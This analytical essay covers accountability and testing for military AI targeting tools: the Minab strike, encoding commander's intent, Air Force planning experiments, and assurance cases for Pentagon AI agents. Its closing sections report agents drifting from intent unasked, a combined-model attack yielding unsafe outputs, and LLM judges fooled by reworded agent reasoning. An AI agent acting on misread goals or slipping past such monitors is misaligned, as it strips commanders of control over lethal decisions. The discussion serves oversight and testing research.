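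In September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that holds hearings but does not write laws, heard testimony on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs. He wanted policymakers to ask how such a system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

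Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned the commission against treating AI as the source of every problem, because it can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Software that compared the 2018 image of Minab with one taken before the wall was built might well have prompted someone to correct the database.

Hegseth's statement settles who is formally responsible, but not whether that person had a fair chance to get the decision right. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that an investigation should examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

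### Records for assigning responsibility

Answering Gary Corn's question for one strike takes at least five records:

| Record | What it would help to establish | What is public about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of the data | Who should have corrected the label or replaced the image | Officials say the old database entry and the analyst's separate note both exist; accounts of the image conflict |
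| The recommendation and its confidence | Whether Maven only passed on the label or also ranked the site highly | Maven's output included the site among first-day targets, but no score is public |
| Model version | Whether testers had examined that version, and whether investigators can run the case again | No version is public, and Palantir has since changed Maven |
| What the approver saw | Whether the screen showed the age of the data or any warning | Nothing |
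| Time taken | Whether the approver had a real chance to check | Only that much of the work on target lists took minutes |

Small differences in these records could change who bears most of the blame. If the approver's screen showed that the image dated from 2019 and the officer approved the target in 40 seconds, much of the responsibility would lie with that officer and with whoever set the pace. If the screen showed no date, investigators would examine the role of the people who designed the display and accepted it for use. If a planner had asked for a new image and a superior had refused to wait, the superior would bear the most responsibility.

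Maven probably logs some of this automatically, but the Pentagon has not said what it kept. The investigators' interviews can fill some gaps, but memory is less reliable than recorded data. Several of the USS Vincennes crew remembered that the aircraft they shot down had been descending, which the ship's tapes disproved. The review of a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The second War on the Rocks article warns that this kind of learning stops if nobody can follow how a system arrived at a target.

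More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target. With complete records, the Pentagon could have answered within days. Officials speaking anonymously have since answered part of the question.

### The inspector general's findings and learning from errors

The Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians, led the Biden administration to adopt a plan in 2022 for reducing civilian harm. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work. The plan also included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, before the Iran war. Hegseth's cuts reduced several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from ten people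 to one.

No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and normally included mapping the civilians around a target. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether a review would have caught the error. The Los Angeles Times version also attributes the lack of a review to a decision to leave the team out of planning, so more staff alone might not have helped.

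In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, released a review of how the department was carrying out its civilian-harm policy. Military Times summarises three of the problems it found:

- the programme had lost staff or seen them reassigned;
- funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm;
- a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

Federal law still requires the Pentagon to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was meant to be a hub for analysis and training.

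The loss of the data platform may matter most for learning from errors. Other entries in the target database may be as old as the one for the Minab school. If one label in 1,000 were wrong in the same way, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include about 13 such mistakes, spread over five weeks and many units. Each unit might treat its own as an isolated accident. Someone with all the reports in one place could see that the mistakes shared a cause, and a senior committee could then order the commands to check every entry older than a certain date.

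Feldstein asked the commission how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and urged it to review whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made a smaller proposal, that the Pentagon should state whether AI contributed to the civilian casualties it reports to Congress each year. Section 1057 of a defence authorisation act requires the annual report but not that information. Units could supply it only if they had recorded the software's recommendations and what people did with them.

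## Writing a commander's intent and assumptions into software

Before the Minab strike, some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If a commander writes down the assumptions behind an operation, programmers can build checks for them and testers can find out whether the checks work. Officers have long written such statements for human subordinates, but statements written for software must be more exact because it can't ask questions or use common sense as people do.

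### Command concepts

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, studied what a commander has to communicate for an operation to succeed. In *Command Concepts*, Builder, Bankes and Nordin (1999) thought engineers were wrong to start by designing systems to send commanders as much information as possible, then add software to sort it.

Builder and colleagues proposed starting with the "command concept", a vision of a coming operation that informs the commander's decisions during it. The concept determines what information matters. The number of vehicles in a battle, for example, is worth reporting only if it bears on the concept. The most valuable message is one that shows the concept is wrong, although most commanders would rather hear that it is right.

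In addition to the purpose and end state that make up commander's intent, a command concept covers timing, terrain, weather, the forces needed and what the enemy is trying to do. It also lists signs that would confirm or refute these expectations, signs that the plan is failing, and what to do if it is.

The study's best example is the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Codebreakers had given Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, a very good forecast of the Japanese attack. His three aircraft carriers waited north-east of Midway under radio silence, so their admirals could hear him but not ask him questions. On 3 June a patrol aircraft reported the enemy's "main body" to the west. Nimitz broadcast that this was only the landing force, and that the Japanese carriers would strike from the north-west at daylight. They did, and American aircraft destroyed all four. Builder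 and colleagues concluded that Nimitz had nothing more he needed to do once his own carriers had sailed.

The patrol aircraft's report seemed to show that the concept was wrong, but Nimitz was right to overrule it. A system that stopped at every contradictory report would have hindered him that day. Whoever writes the warning signs therefore has to specify how much evidence should trigger one.

Midway was also an unusually easy case, because few commanders have read so much of the enemy's plan. The study covers only six battles, and the "ideal" concept for each was written with hindsight. One of the six is Market Garden, the failed Allied airborne operation of 1944. Field Marshal Montgomery had expressed his concept clearly, but it was unsound, and it did not change despite correct intelligence. Software that carried out this concept faithfully would have hastened the operation's failure.

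### Advance control directives and SYNTHComm

Two recent proposals have a similar aim for machines, though neither cites the RAND study.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt addresses autonomous weapons that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. She suggests that commanders make the important decisions beforehand, at a human pace. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

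To prepare an "advance control directive", a commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operators. They would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until people could judge the systems' behaviour. The signed directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. It would also cover legal obligations, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records needed for a later review.

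Most of this would also suit an advisory tool, as would the idea of informed consent that Devitt takes from medicine. If a doctor gives a patient misleading information, the patient's directive may not be valid. Similarly, she argues, a commander who has received only part of the relevant information has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible for the result. On that view, a commander should see a tool's test results, including the bad ones, before signing anything.

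In May 2026 Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, a Pentagon college, proposed "synthesized command and control", or SYNTHComm. Their opinion article in Breaking Defense, *Synthesized Command & Control*, presents the idea as their own view, not the university's. They argue that asking a person to approve each strike comes too late, because algorithms have by then positioned forces and ranked targets. They would put the commander's intent into the software from the start, as constraints and weights.

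Their mathematical model borrows from signal processing. A(f) describes how much of the system's behaviour changes at each frequency f. Low frequencies stand for things that seldom change, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, and the result is the system's actual behaviour, S(f). If the weighting is a simple multiplication, then:

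S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Software could give different weights to a mission's long-term aims and to quick reactions, much as an audio equaliser turns up the bass and turns down the treble. A weight of 1 would leave the long-term aims at full strength, while a weight of 0.25 would cut quick reactions to a quarter.

The model is still a sketch. S(f) means the system's behaviour in the text but "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption. A larger problem is that frequency measures how often something changes, not how important it is. If the weights suppress quick reactions to keep the system steady, they may also suppress its response to a sudden, short-lived input, such as a report that refugees have just reached an enemy gun position.

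The proposal has also changed quickly. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (September 2025), Annett and Giordano wanted immediate human approval whenever a system designated or attacked a target, and wrote that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately. Eight months later they called the standard answer, human approval of every lethal act, "as obvious as it is wrong". The later article reports no trial showing that systems have become better at interpreting intent.

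| | What people settle beforehand | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Command concept | The commander's expectations, and the signs that would refute them | How subordinates act on the concept |
| Advance control directive | Authorised missions, conditions, options and responsibilities | The machine's choices within those limits, and the legal requirements, which each country must decide |
| SYNTHComm | Constraints, weights and rules for adjusting them | How to derive the numbers from an order, and how to test them |

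### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested the narrower question of whether AI tools can quickly produce usable plans from an order and a set of facts. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software developers had about two weeks to build tools alongside military crews.

The April experiment concerned which actions against an object are "permissible, possible and desirable" (Executive Gov, 2025). The rules determine what is permissible, fuel and range determine much of what is possible, and what is desirable depends on the commander. Breaking Defense reports that, according to the Air Force, the tools made decisions seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people.

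In the second experiment, seven teams built tools to choose a weapon for a known target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force publication by Henley, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem, so their order matters a great deal. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent. The published results don't measure how well the ranking matched what a commander wanted.

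Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the machines' plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. One change to a single company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Unlike a tired planner's mistake, a fault in an algorithm can spoil hundreds of plans in the same way.

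Claims about speed also need some care. People wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the machines wrote ten in about eight seconds. The machines therefore finished about 120 times faster, but Breaking Defense compares plans per second and gets a factor of 400. Ohlund's own figure was 16, as quoted in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026).

In the third experiment, in September, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan whole operations, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. They took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard, and the tools could produce plans in under a minute.

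Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under time pressure.
- One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The crews worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.
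- Everyone received about 20 pages of material, from the commander's intent to tables of missile performance. People forgot parts of it under pressure, and the best machines did not.
- The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data and "translated all the narratives" so that its software could use them.
- None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The company's staff had done much of the work of turning an order into a form that software can use, so the 97 percent does not show that a machine can do this alone during a battle. The simulation also could not fully include weather, even though weather had caused trouble for the tools in the previous experiment, so the organisers added it by hand.

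The Air Force organised the experiments, evaluated the plans and announced the results. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, collected data on the crews' performance and workload in the second experiment. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense defines a "viable and tactically valid" plan. The phrase suggests the aircraft could reach the target and the tactics were sound. A plan could meet both conditions and still defeat the commander's purpose, for example by destroying a bridge that the force needed the next day.

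The comparison also pits the best tool against people in general, and the published figures omit the other tools' results. The Air Force expects people to correct the machine's drafts, but the figures don't show how many plans were valid after such corrections. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the drafts "about 80% solutions" and a good basis for further work. In a follow-on experiment in May 2026, early data again showed faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop, but the analysis was not finished.

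### In the Moment

Some decisions have no answer that every expert would call valid. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme on such cases, In the Moment. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an effort to help people make triage decisions in medical emergencies. Suppose one casualty will probably die even with surgery, and another will lose a leg without it. Two experienced medics with one operating table may disagree about whom to treat first without either being mistaken.

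DARPA's approach, in a programme launched in 2022, is to measure a decision-maker's priorities and match an algorithm to them. At launch, it planned a blind comparison in which triage professionals would see decisions by people, matched algorithms and ordinary algorithms, without knowing which was which. They would then say which decision-maker they would hand the decision to.

The DASH experiments tested whether a plan would work, while this design tests whether a professional would trust the decision-maker. Commanders need evidence on both. But people may trust an algorithm because it shares their faults. The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic who always treats friendly soldiers before wounded enemies breaks this rule, and so will an algorithm that matches the medic's decisions perfectly.

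### A river crossing

In an invented example, a division must cross a river at night to reach a besieged city. Enemy artillery could destroy the division's two floating bridges, so the staff use a tool that searches drone video and radar data for guns and proposes them as targets. Officers decide which ones to strike. The commander's intent reads: "Get two brigades across by 06:00, ready to advance on the city. Protect the bridges. Keep the town on the far bank standing and its road open."

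A concept of operations for the tool could have these fields:

| Field | Commander's entry | Setting | Test requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy guns from hitting the bridges until both brigades are across | Rank guns by the damage they could do to a bridge in the next 30 minutes | In at least 190 of 200 simulated crossings, the gun that would hit a bridge first is in the top three |
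| Area | The far bank to a depth of 25 km, except the town and a hospital | A map boundary, with no nominations within 500 m of the exceptions | Testers place guns on both sides of each line, with realistic position errors, and get no nomination from a forbidden zone |
| Time window | 22:00 to 06:00 | The tool works only between these times, and each nomination expires after eight minutes | Nominations disappear on time even if messages arrive late |
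| Permitted target types | Howitzers and rocket launchers | Other objects appear on the map but cannot become nominations | Testers mix guns with decoys, farm machines and fire engines, at night and in rain, and count false nominations and missed guns |
| Approval level | The artillery commander, a colonel, or the division commander if civilians may be within 300 m | The tool sends each nomination to the right officer | No nomination goes to a more junior officer, even if the colonel's terminal fails |
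| Stop conditions | Both brigades are across, the drone video fails for five minutes, a strike hits anything civilian, or the commander orders a stop | Any one of these ends all nominations | Testers trigger each condition and time how long old nominations stay on any screen |

The assumptions need a table of their own, because each must have a warning sign and a response:

| Assumption | Warning sign | Setting | Test requirement |
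|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians have left the farms around the guns | Drone video shows people or cars on the farm roads | Hold nominations within 1 km and alert the colonel | Testers insert video of families in cars and count missed warnings and false alarms |
| Guns stay in place for ten minutes after firing | Two strikes in a row find an empty position | Cut the life of a nomination to four minutes and tell the staff | Simulated gun crews move after three, six or twelve minutes |
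| No friendly troops are more than 2 km past the river before 04:00 | A unit reports from beyond that line, or stops reporting | Block nominations wherever the unit could be | Testers switch off one unit's radio and move it forward |
| The bridges are at the planned sites | Engineers report that a bridge has moved or sunk | Suspend the ranking until the staff enter the new site | Testers move a bridge 3 km during a simulated crossing |

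At 03:10 the current carries away the southern bridge, and engineers begin another one 3 km upstream. The last row of the table makes the tool suspend its ranking, and the staff enter the new site or choose targets themselves. Without that row, the tool would keep ranking guns by their threat to a bridge that no longer existed, and its list would look normal.

The false alarms in the first row matter as much as the missed warnings. If the software mistakes army trucks for family cars, it will withhold nominations while shells land on the bridge. The commander has to decide beforehand how many such delays are acceptable, and may want different limits before and after soldiers start to cross.

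Times and boundaries are easy to turn into settings. Other parts of the intent are much harder:

- **"Keep the town standing."** The setting forbids every nomination in or near the town. The commander may have meant "avoid the town if you can". If the enemy moves a gun into a schoolyard and starts shelling a bridge full of soldiers, an officer can work out which meaning fits and whether a strike would be lawful. The tool will not nominate the gun.
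- **Surprise.** If the division attacks only guns near the real crossing sites, the enemy can guess where the sites are. An officer who understands this will attack some guns elsewhere, but the tool will put them at the bottom of its list.
- **The larger aim.** At 05:00 the enemy's guns begin to withdraw. They no longer threaten the bridges, so their rank falls, though tomorrow they may shell the troops on their way to the city.
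- **Acceptable risk.** At Midway, Nimitz told his admirals to avoid exposing their ships to a superior force unless they had a good prospect of doing greater damage. One of them, Raymond Spruance, withdrew eastwards after sinking the carriers because he did not want to meet battleships in the dark. For software, somebody would have to turn "good prospect" into a number.

Staff could add a rule for each of these once they had thought of it, but some rules would conflict. For example, following a rule to attack distant guns for surprise uses up shells that may be needed an hour later to protect the bridges under another rule.

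### Objections and replies

Commanders deliberately leave their intent open to interpretation. A US Army manual quoted by Builder and colleagues states that intent should empower subordinates, not restrain them. Devitt mentions the Battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed plan with fixed phases nearly led British forces to disaster. Turning intent into software settings could bring back the rigidity that intent was supposed to prevent.

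The reply is that officers and software need different orders. Devitt expects orders for machines to be longer and more analytical, while people keep the freedom to decide how to get the job done. In the river example, the colonel would still have the three sentences of intent and could attack a gun that the tool had not nominated. This works only if the colonel has time to look beyond the list. Annett and Giordano's point about late approval also applies, because by 03:00 a tired staff may treat the nominations as the only choices. Examiners could test for this with an exercise in which the most important gun is missing from the list.

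Another objection is that weights hide value judgements. Suppose the tool scores each gun as follows:

score = 100 × probability that it hits a bridge − k × expected civilian casualties

Gun A has a 90 percent chance of hitting a bridge, but attacking it would probably injure or kill six civilians. Gun B has a 50 percent chance, and there are no civilians nearby. The software scores each gun by taking its percentage chance of a hit and subtracting k points for each expected civilian casualty. If k is 5, gun A ranks first with 60 points to gun B's 50. If k is 8, gun A scores 42 and gun B ranks first. The order changes when k is about 6.7. The colonel sees only the ranked list, not the value of k, which an engineer may have chosen months earlier to make the test results look sensible.

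Planners make the same trade-off without software but seldom write it down. Writing down k at least lets the commander and a lawyer question it before the operation. The tool could also show which rankings would change if k were somewhat higher or lower, and send those cases to a person. Legal prohibitions, such as a rule against attacking a functioning hospital, should be constraints rather than weights, because a valuable enough target would outweigh a weighted prohibition. Proportionality does not work well as either a constraint or a weight, because an officer has to judge it for each attack, so the score can only help decide which gun the officer considers first.

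The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can foresee every case. Devitt acknowledges that experience with advance care directives, her medical model, supports the critics. Patients' conditions change quickly, conversations about future treatment rarely cover what actually happens, and much research has failed to link the directives to the outcomes that matter. War is no more predictable than medicine, and she asks, for example, whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help people on a stranded ship. If commanders leave stranded ships out of the directive, they have in effect ordered the vessel to sail on.

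Her answer is that a machine's tasks can be narrower than a patient's life. A commander can authorise only functions whose behaviour people can plan for, and the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. That makes it more predictable than a patient, though patients sometimes change their minds in response to facts that the directive left out.

Listing more assumptions helps only up to a point. If each assumption has an independent 95 percent chance of holding all night, a list of four will hold in full on 81 percent of nights and a list of twelve on only 54 percent. A thorough concept of operations will therefore interrupt the tool often, and staff who see many harmless interruptions may start to override them.

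The commander also has to decide what the tool does when an assumption fails or the concept of operations doesn't cover the situation. For a tool that nominates guns as targets, the cautious default is to stop and show why. The bridges then remain in danger while the colonel's staff find the guns by hand, which they can do only if they have kept practising without the tool.

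## Agent Network: what an assurance case for AI agents must show

The river-crossing tool works within limits that a staff can write down and testers can check one at a time. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a decision-support project built from AI agents, which are harder to limit in this way. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal over many steps, choosing as it goes which data to look up and which other programs to run.

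### What the Pentagon announced

Agent Network is the second of seven projects under the AI strategy of January 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office (CDAO) leads the work with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The suppliers include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates agents.

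Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported in May that the plan is to put agents into command systems such as Maven. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. A fault in a widely shared agent could therefore reach many headquarters at once.

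The Department of War states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". But CDAO says its scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will include predictive targeting, with people in supervisory roles. An agent could decide which reports to read, discard most of the possible targets and draft the three options that a commander sees without "selecting" a target in the Pentagon's sense.

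The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. CDAO plans to build a common framework first and deploy the first targeting agents within a year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a test plan, an error rate or the standard agents must meet since the announcement. There is some internal oversight. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) notes that each of the seven projects has a single accountable leader, who reports monthly to the deputy secretary and the chief technology officer and must also meet "aggressive timelines".

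Sceptics have questioned both the technology and the oversight. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model does only a fixed amount of computation for each word or word fragment, so it cannot reliably perform tasks that need more. This limit applies to the model alone. An agent can pass a hard calculation to an ordinary program, although it may fail to do so when it should. On oversight, a defence intelligence official outside the project told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The official was describing a department where many offices are starting to build their own agents, which is harder to control than one managed project.

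### Claim, evidence and argument

Whether testing is "rigorous" depends on what the testers are trying to establish. An assurance case sets this out. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into three parts:

- **Claim:** what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use.
- **Evidence:** what people have observed of the system that bears on the claim.
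- **Argument:** why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in the field.

There is no basis for confidence in a claim without evidence. If the claim is missing, testers collect data that satisfy a procedure but do not help anyone decide. A missing argument is harder to notice because a file with a clear claim and many results looks complete.

A small assurance case for the river-crossing tool could start with this claim: "Tonight, no more than one in 100 of the tool's nominations will be something other than an enemy gun or rocket launcher." The evidence is a set of night trials in which testers mixed guns with decoys, farm machines and fire engines. The tool made 300 nominations, all of them correct. The argument then has to connect the test range to the far bank of the river:

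| Reason to think the trials apply tonight | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| The drones carry the same cameras as in the trials | A replacement drone arrives with a different sensor |
| The far bank resembles the test range | Snow falls, or smoke from the town drifts across the farms |
| The enemy's decoys are like those the testers used | The enemy has obtained better ones |
| The software version and settings are the ones tested | The supplier sends an update, or someone lowers the detection threshold |
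| The 300 results were independent of one another | Most of them came from a few similar scenes |

An officer can check the right-hand column an hour before the crossing. If it is snowing, the 300 nominations were still correct, but they no longer support the claim.

The claim also doesn't cover missed guns. A tool that nominated one obvious gun a night would satisfy it while the other guns destroyed the bridges. The case therefore needs a second claim about missed guns. For this claim, the commander's concept of operations required success in at least 190 of 200 simulated crossings. If the tool succeeds in exactly 190, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

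### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Let *p* be the chance that a nomination is wrong. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 of them is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the true error rate is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A higher error rate would make that result even less likely, so testers who see no errors can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. For *n* trials without an error, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

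This is an upper limit, so the true error rate may be much lower. But if a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day, a rate just under 1 percent would produce about ten errors a day. For the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days in Iran, the same rate would mean about 130 errors. Lowering the limit to one error a day at 1,000 recommendations takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and lowering it to one every ten days takes about 30,000. If a single error occurs in testing, the testers would need 473 trials instead of 300 to support the original claim.

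The calculation requires independent trials. Suppose the testers filmed ten scenes and made 30 versions of each by changing the angle or the light. If the tool recognises the gun in one version, it will probably recognise it in the others, so the 300 trials contain less information than they seem to. Statisticians make a rough correction with this formula, where *m* is the number of trials per scene and *r* measures how alike the results within a scene are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical):

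effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

| Similarity within a scene (*r*) | Effective trials | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that limit allows per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% | 143 |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 259 |

The testers saw the same perfect score in every row. Only the argument about independence changed.

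The calculation also assumes that the staff will use the system the testers examined. If each trial takes ten minutes, 300 trials take 50 hours, which is too long to repeat daily for software that changes every day. Checking 30 recommendations a day is more realistic, but a day without errors then supports an upper limit of only about 10 percent on the error rate.

Agents make both conditions harder to meet. If each of 20 steps has a 1 percent chance of going wrong when the earlier steps were right, about 18 percent of runs will contain a mistake, and later steps may build on it. Many agents also keep a memory between tasks, so one trial can affect the next. Testers can make the trials independent again by wiping the memory before each one, but then their results describe an agent with an empty memory, which differs from the agent a staff has worked with for a month.

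### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues wrote their study for a research programme at Arcadia Impact and published it in August 2026. They reviewed 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. A practice counted only if the source made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. The researchers then identified each method's assumptions and compared them with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and delegation. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists found through personal contacts.

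They ended up with eight assumptions in four groups:

| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | An agent puts together new actions as it goes, and two that look alike may have very different consequences |
| Specifiability | They know in advance what inputs the system will receive | An agent chooses its own sources while it is running |
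| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | New tools and agents can join after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Early differences grow from step to step, and memory links one run to the next |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory can change an agent's behaviour without any new software |
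| Stability | The goal stays the same throughout | An agent may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text, which no specification fixes in advance |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Behaviour is opaque and changeable, and there is more of it to watch |

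Richard and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with an agent that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other moves the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classed both as "unit reassignments" and tried only the first would learn nothing about the second.

The researchers inferred from published descriptions, not experiments, that agents would strain these methods. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the problems. The study is therefore good evidence about what the public methods can establish, but it does not show how often military agents fail.

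### When adapting and misreading look the same

In one of the study's command scenarios, a system coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters. It reorders priorities at all three levels as the situation changes, without a request. It may do so in response to new intelligence, as the commander wants, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The two cases look identical from the outside, and because each headquarters gives new tasks to those below it, a misreading can spread before anyone questions it.

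The same thing could happen at the river. Halfway through the crossing, an agent moves the guns near the northern bridge to the top of its list. The colonel gets the same list whether the agent has processed a report that enemy gunners have found that bridge or has treated the southern crossing as complete because one brigade is already across.

Testers could save the run and replay it without the report. If the list still changes, the report was not the reason. If it no longer changes, the report mattered, but the agent may still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Richard and colleagues expect such methods to show which inputs an output depended on, but not to fully establish the cause. They found no accepted criterion for telling useful adaptation from what they call goal drift.

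In a second scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When one watch relieves another, the new officers inherit that picture, which mixes sensor observations with the agent's inferences without marking which is which. A contact labelled "hostile submarine" could be a sonar detection or a guess from six hours earlier, and each new watch has more reason to take it as settled. Because nobody has changed the software, the usual rules do not require a new test. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would return the agent to the condition in which it was tested, but it would also destroy the continuity the navy wanted from it.

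An agent planning a campaign might delegate supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents. Each could return a plan that is sound on its own, but the plans might assume different timetables and different positions for the same forces. Testing the subagents separately would not reveal the conflict. Staff officers find such conflicts when they talk to one another to coordinate their plans, but the agent replaces those conversations.

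### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim about how a whole system of agents will behave. They think testers could support ten narrower claims if the methods mature:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is suitable for one defined role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared operating domain, as with self-driving cars | An enemy makes the setting much harder to define than a road |
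| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine | Step-by-step review of the agent's actions and automatic checks on their order | Review is slow, and open-ended reasoning has no full specification |
| High-consequence actions obey set rules | A separate program that checks each action and blocks violations | A general mission goal is too vague to turn into such a rule |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting point, then monitoring in service | A good average can hide severe instability in particular cases |
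| Testers can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replayed runs and deliberate changes to the memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
| Corrections reach everything that depended on the wrong information | Tests that correct a fact and follow it through memories, summaries and subagents | Harm may occur before every copy is corrected |
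| Tests of single agents still hold for the group, or testers can measure the difference | Runs with different group structures, and attacks on the whole group | There are too many combinations to test them all |
| Testers can observe and describe what agents pass to one another | Deliberately distorted messages, and formal records of each handover | Standards for such handovers are still new |
| Testers can trace a failure in the group to its origin | Known faults planted at handovers | Checks may pass a message that is well formed but wrong |
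| Testers can detect new behaviour that arises only in the group | Long-term monitoring of consistency, tool use and coordination | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

A commander could use the claim about enforceable rules soonest. At the river, a separate program could block any nomination within 500 metres of the hospital, however the agent arrived at it. Testers could check that program with ordinary methods because it does not learn and has no memory. It would still need a correct map, and it could not enforce "keep the town standing", because that requires judgement.

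Claims about groups of agents have the weakest support. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two supposedly safe models obtained unsafe results 43 percent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. This shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, but it does not predict how often an ordinary group of agents would fail, because the attacker chose the combination deliberately. Group effects are also hard to measure. The study cites an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

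No one can read thousands of step-by-step records, so developers use a second language model as a judge. Researchers have found that rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to find cases for a person to review, but not for certification.

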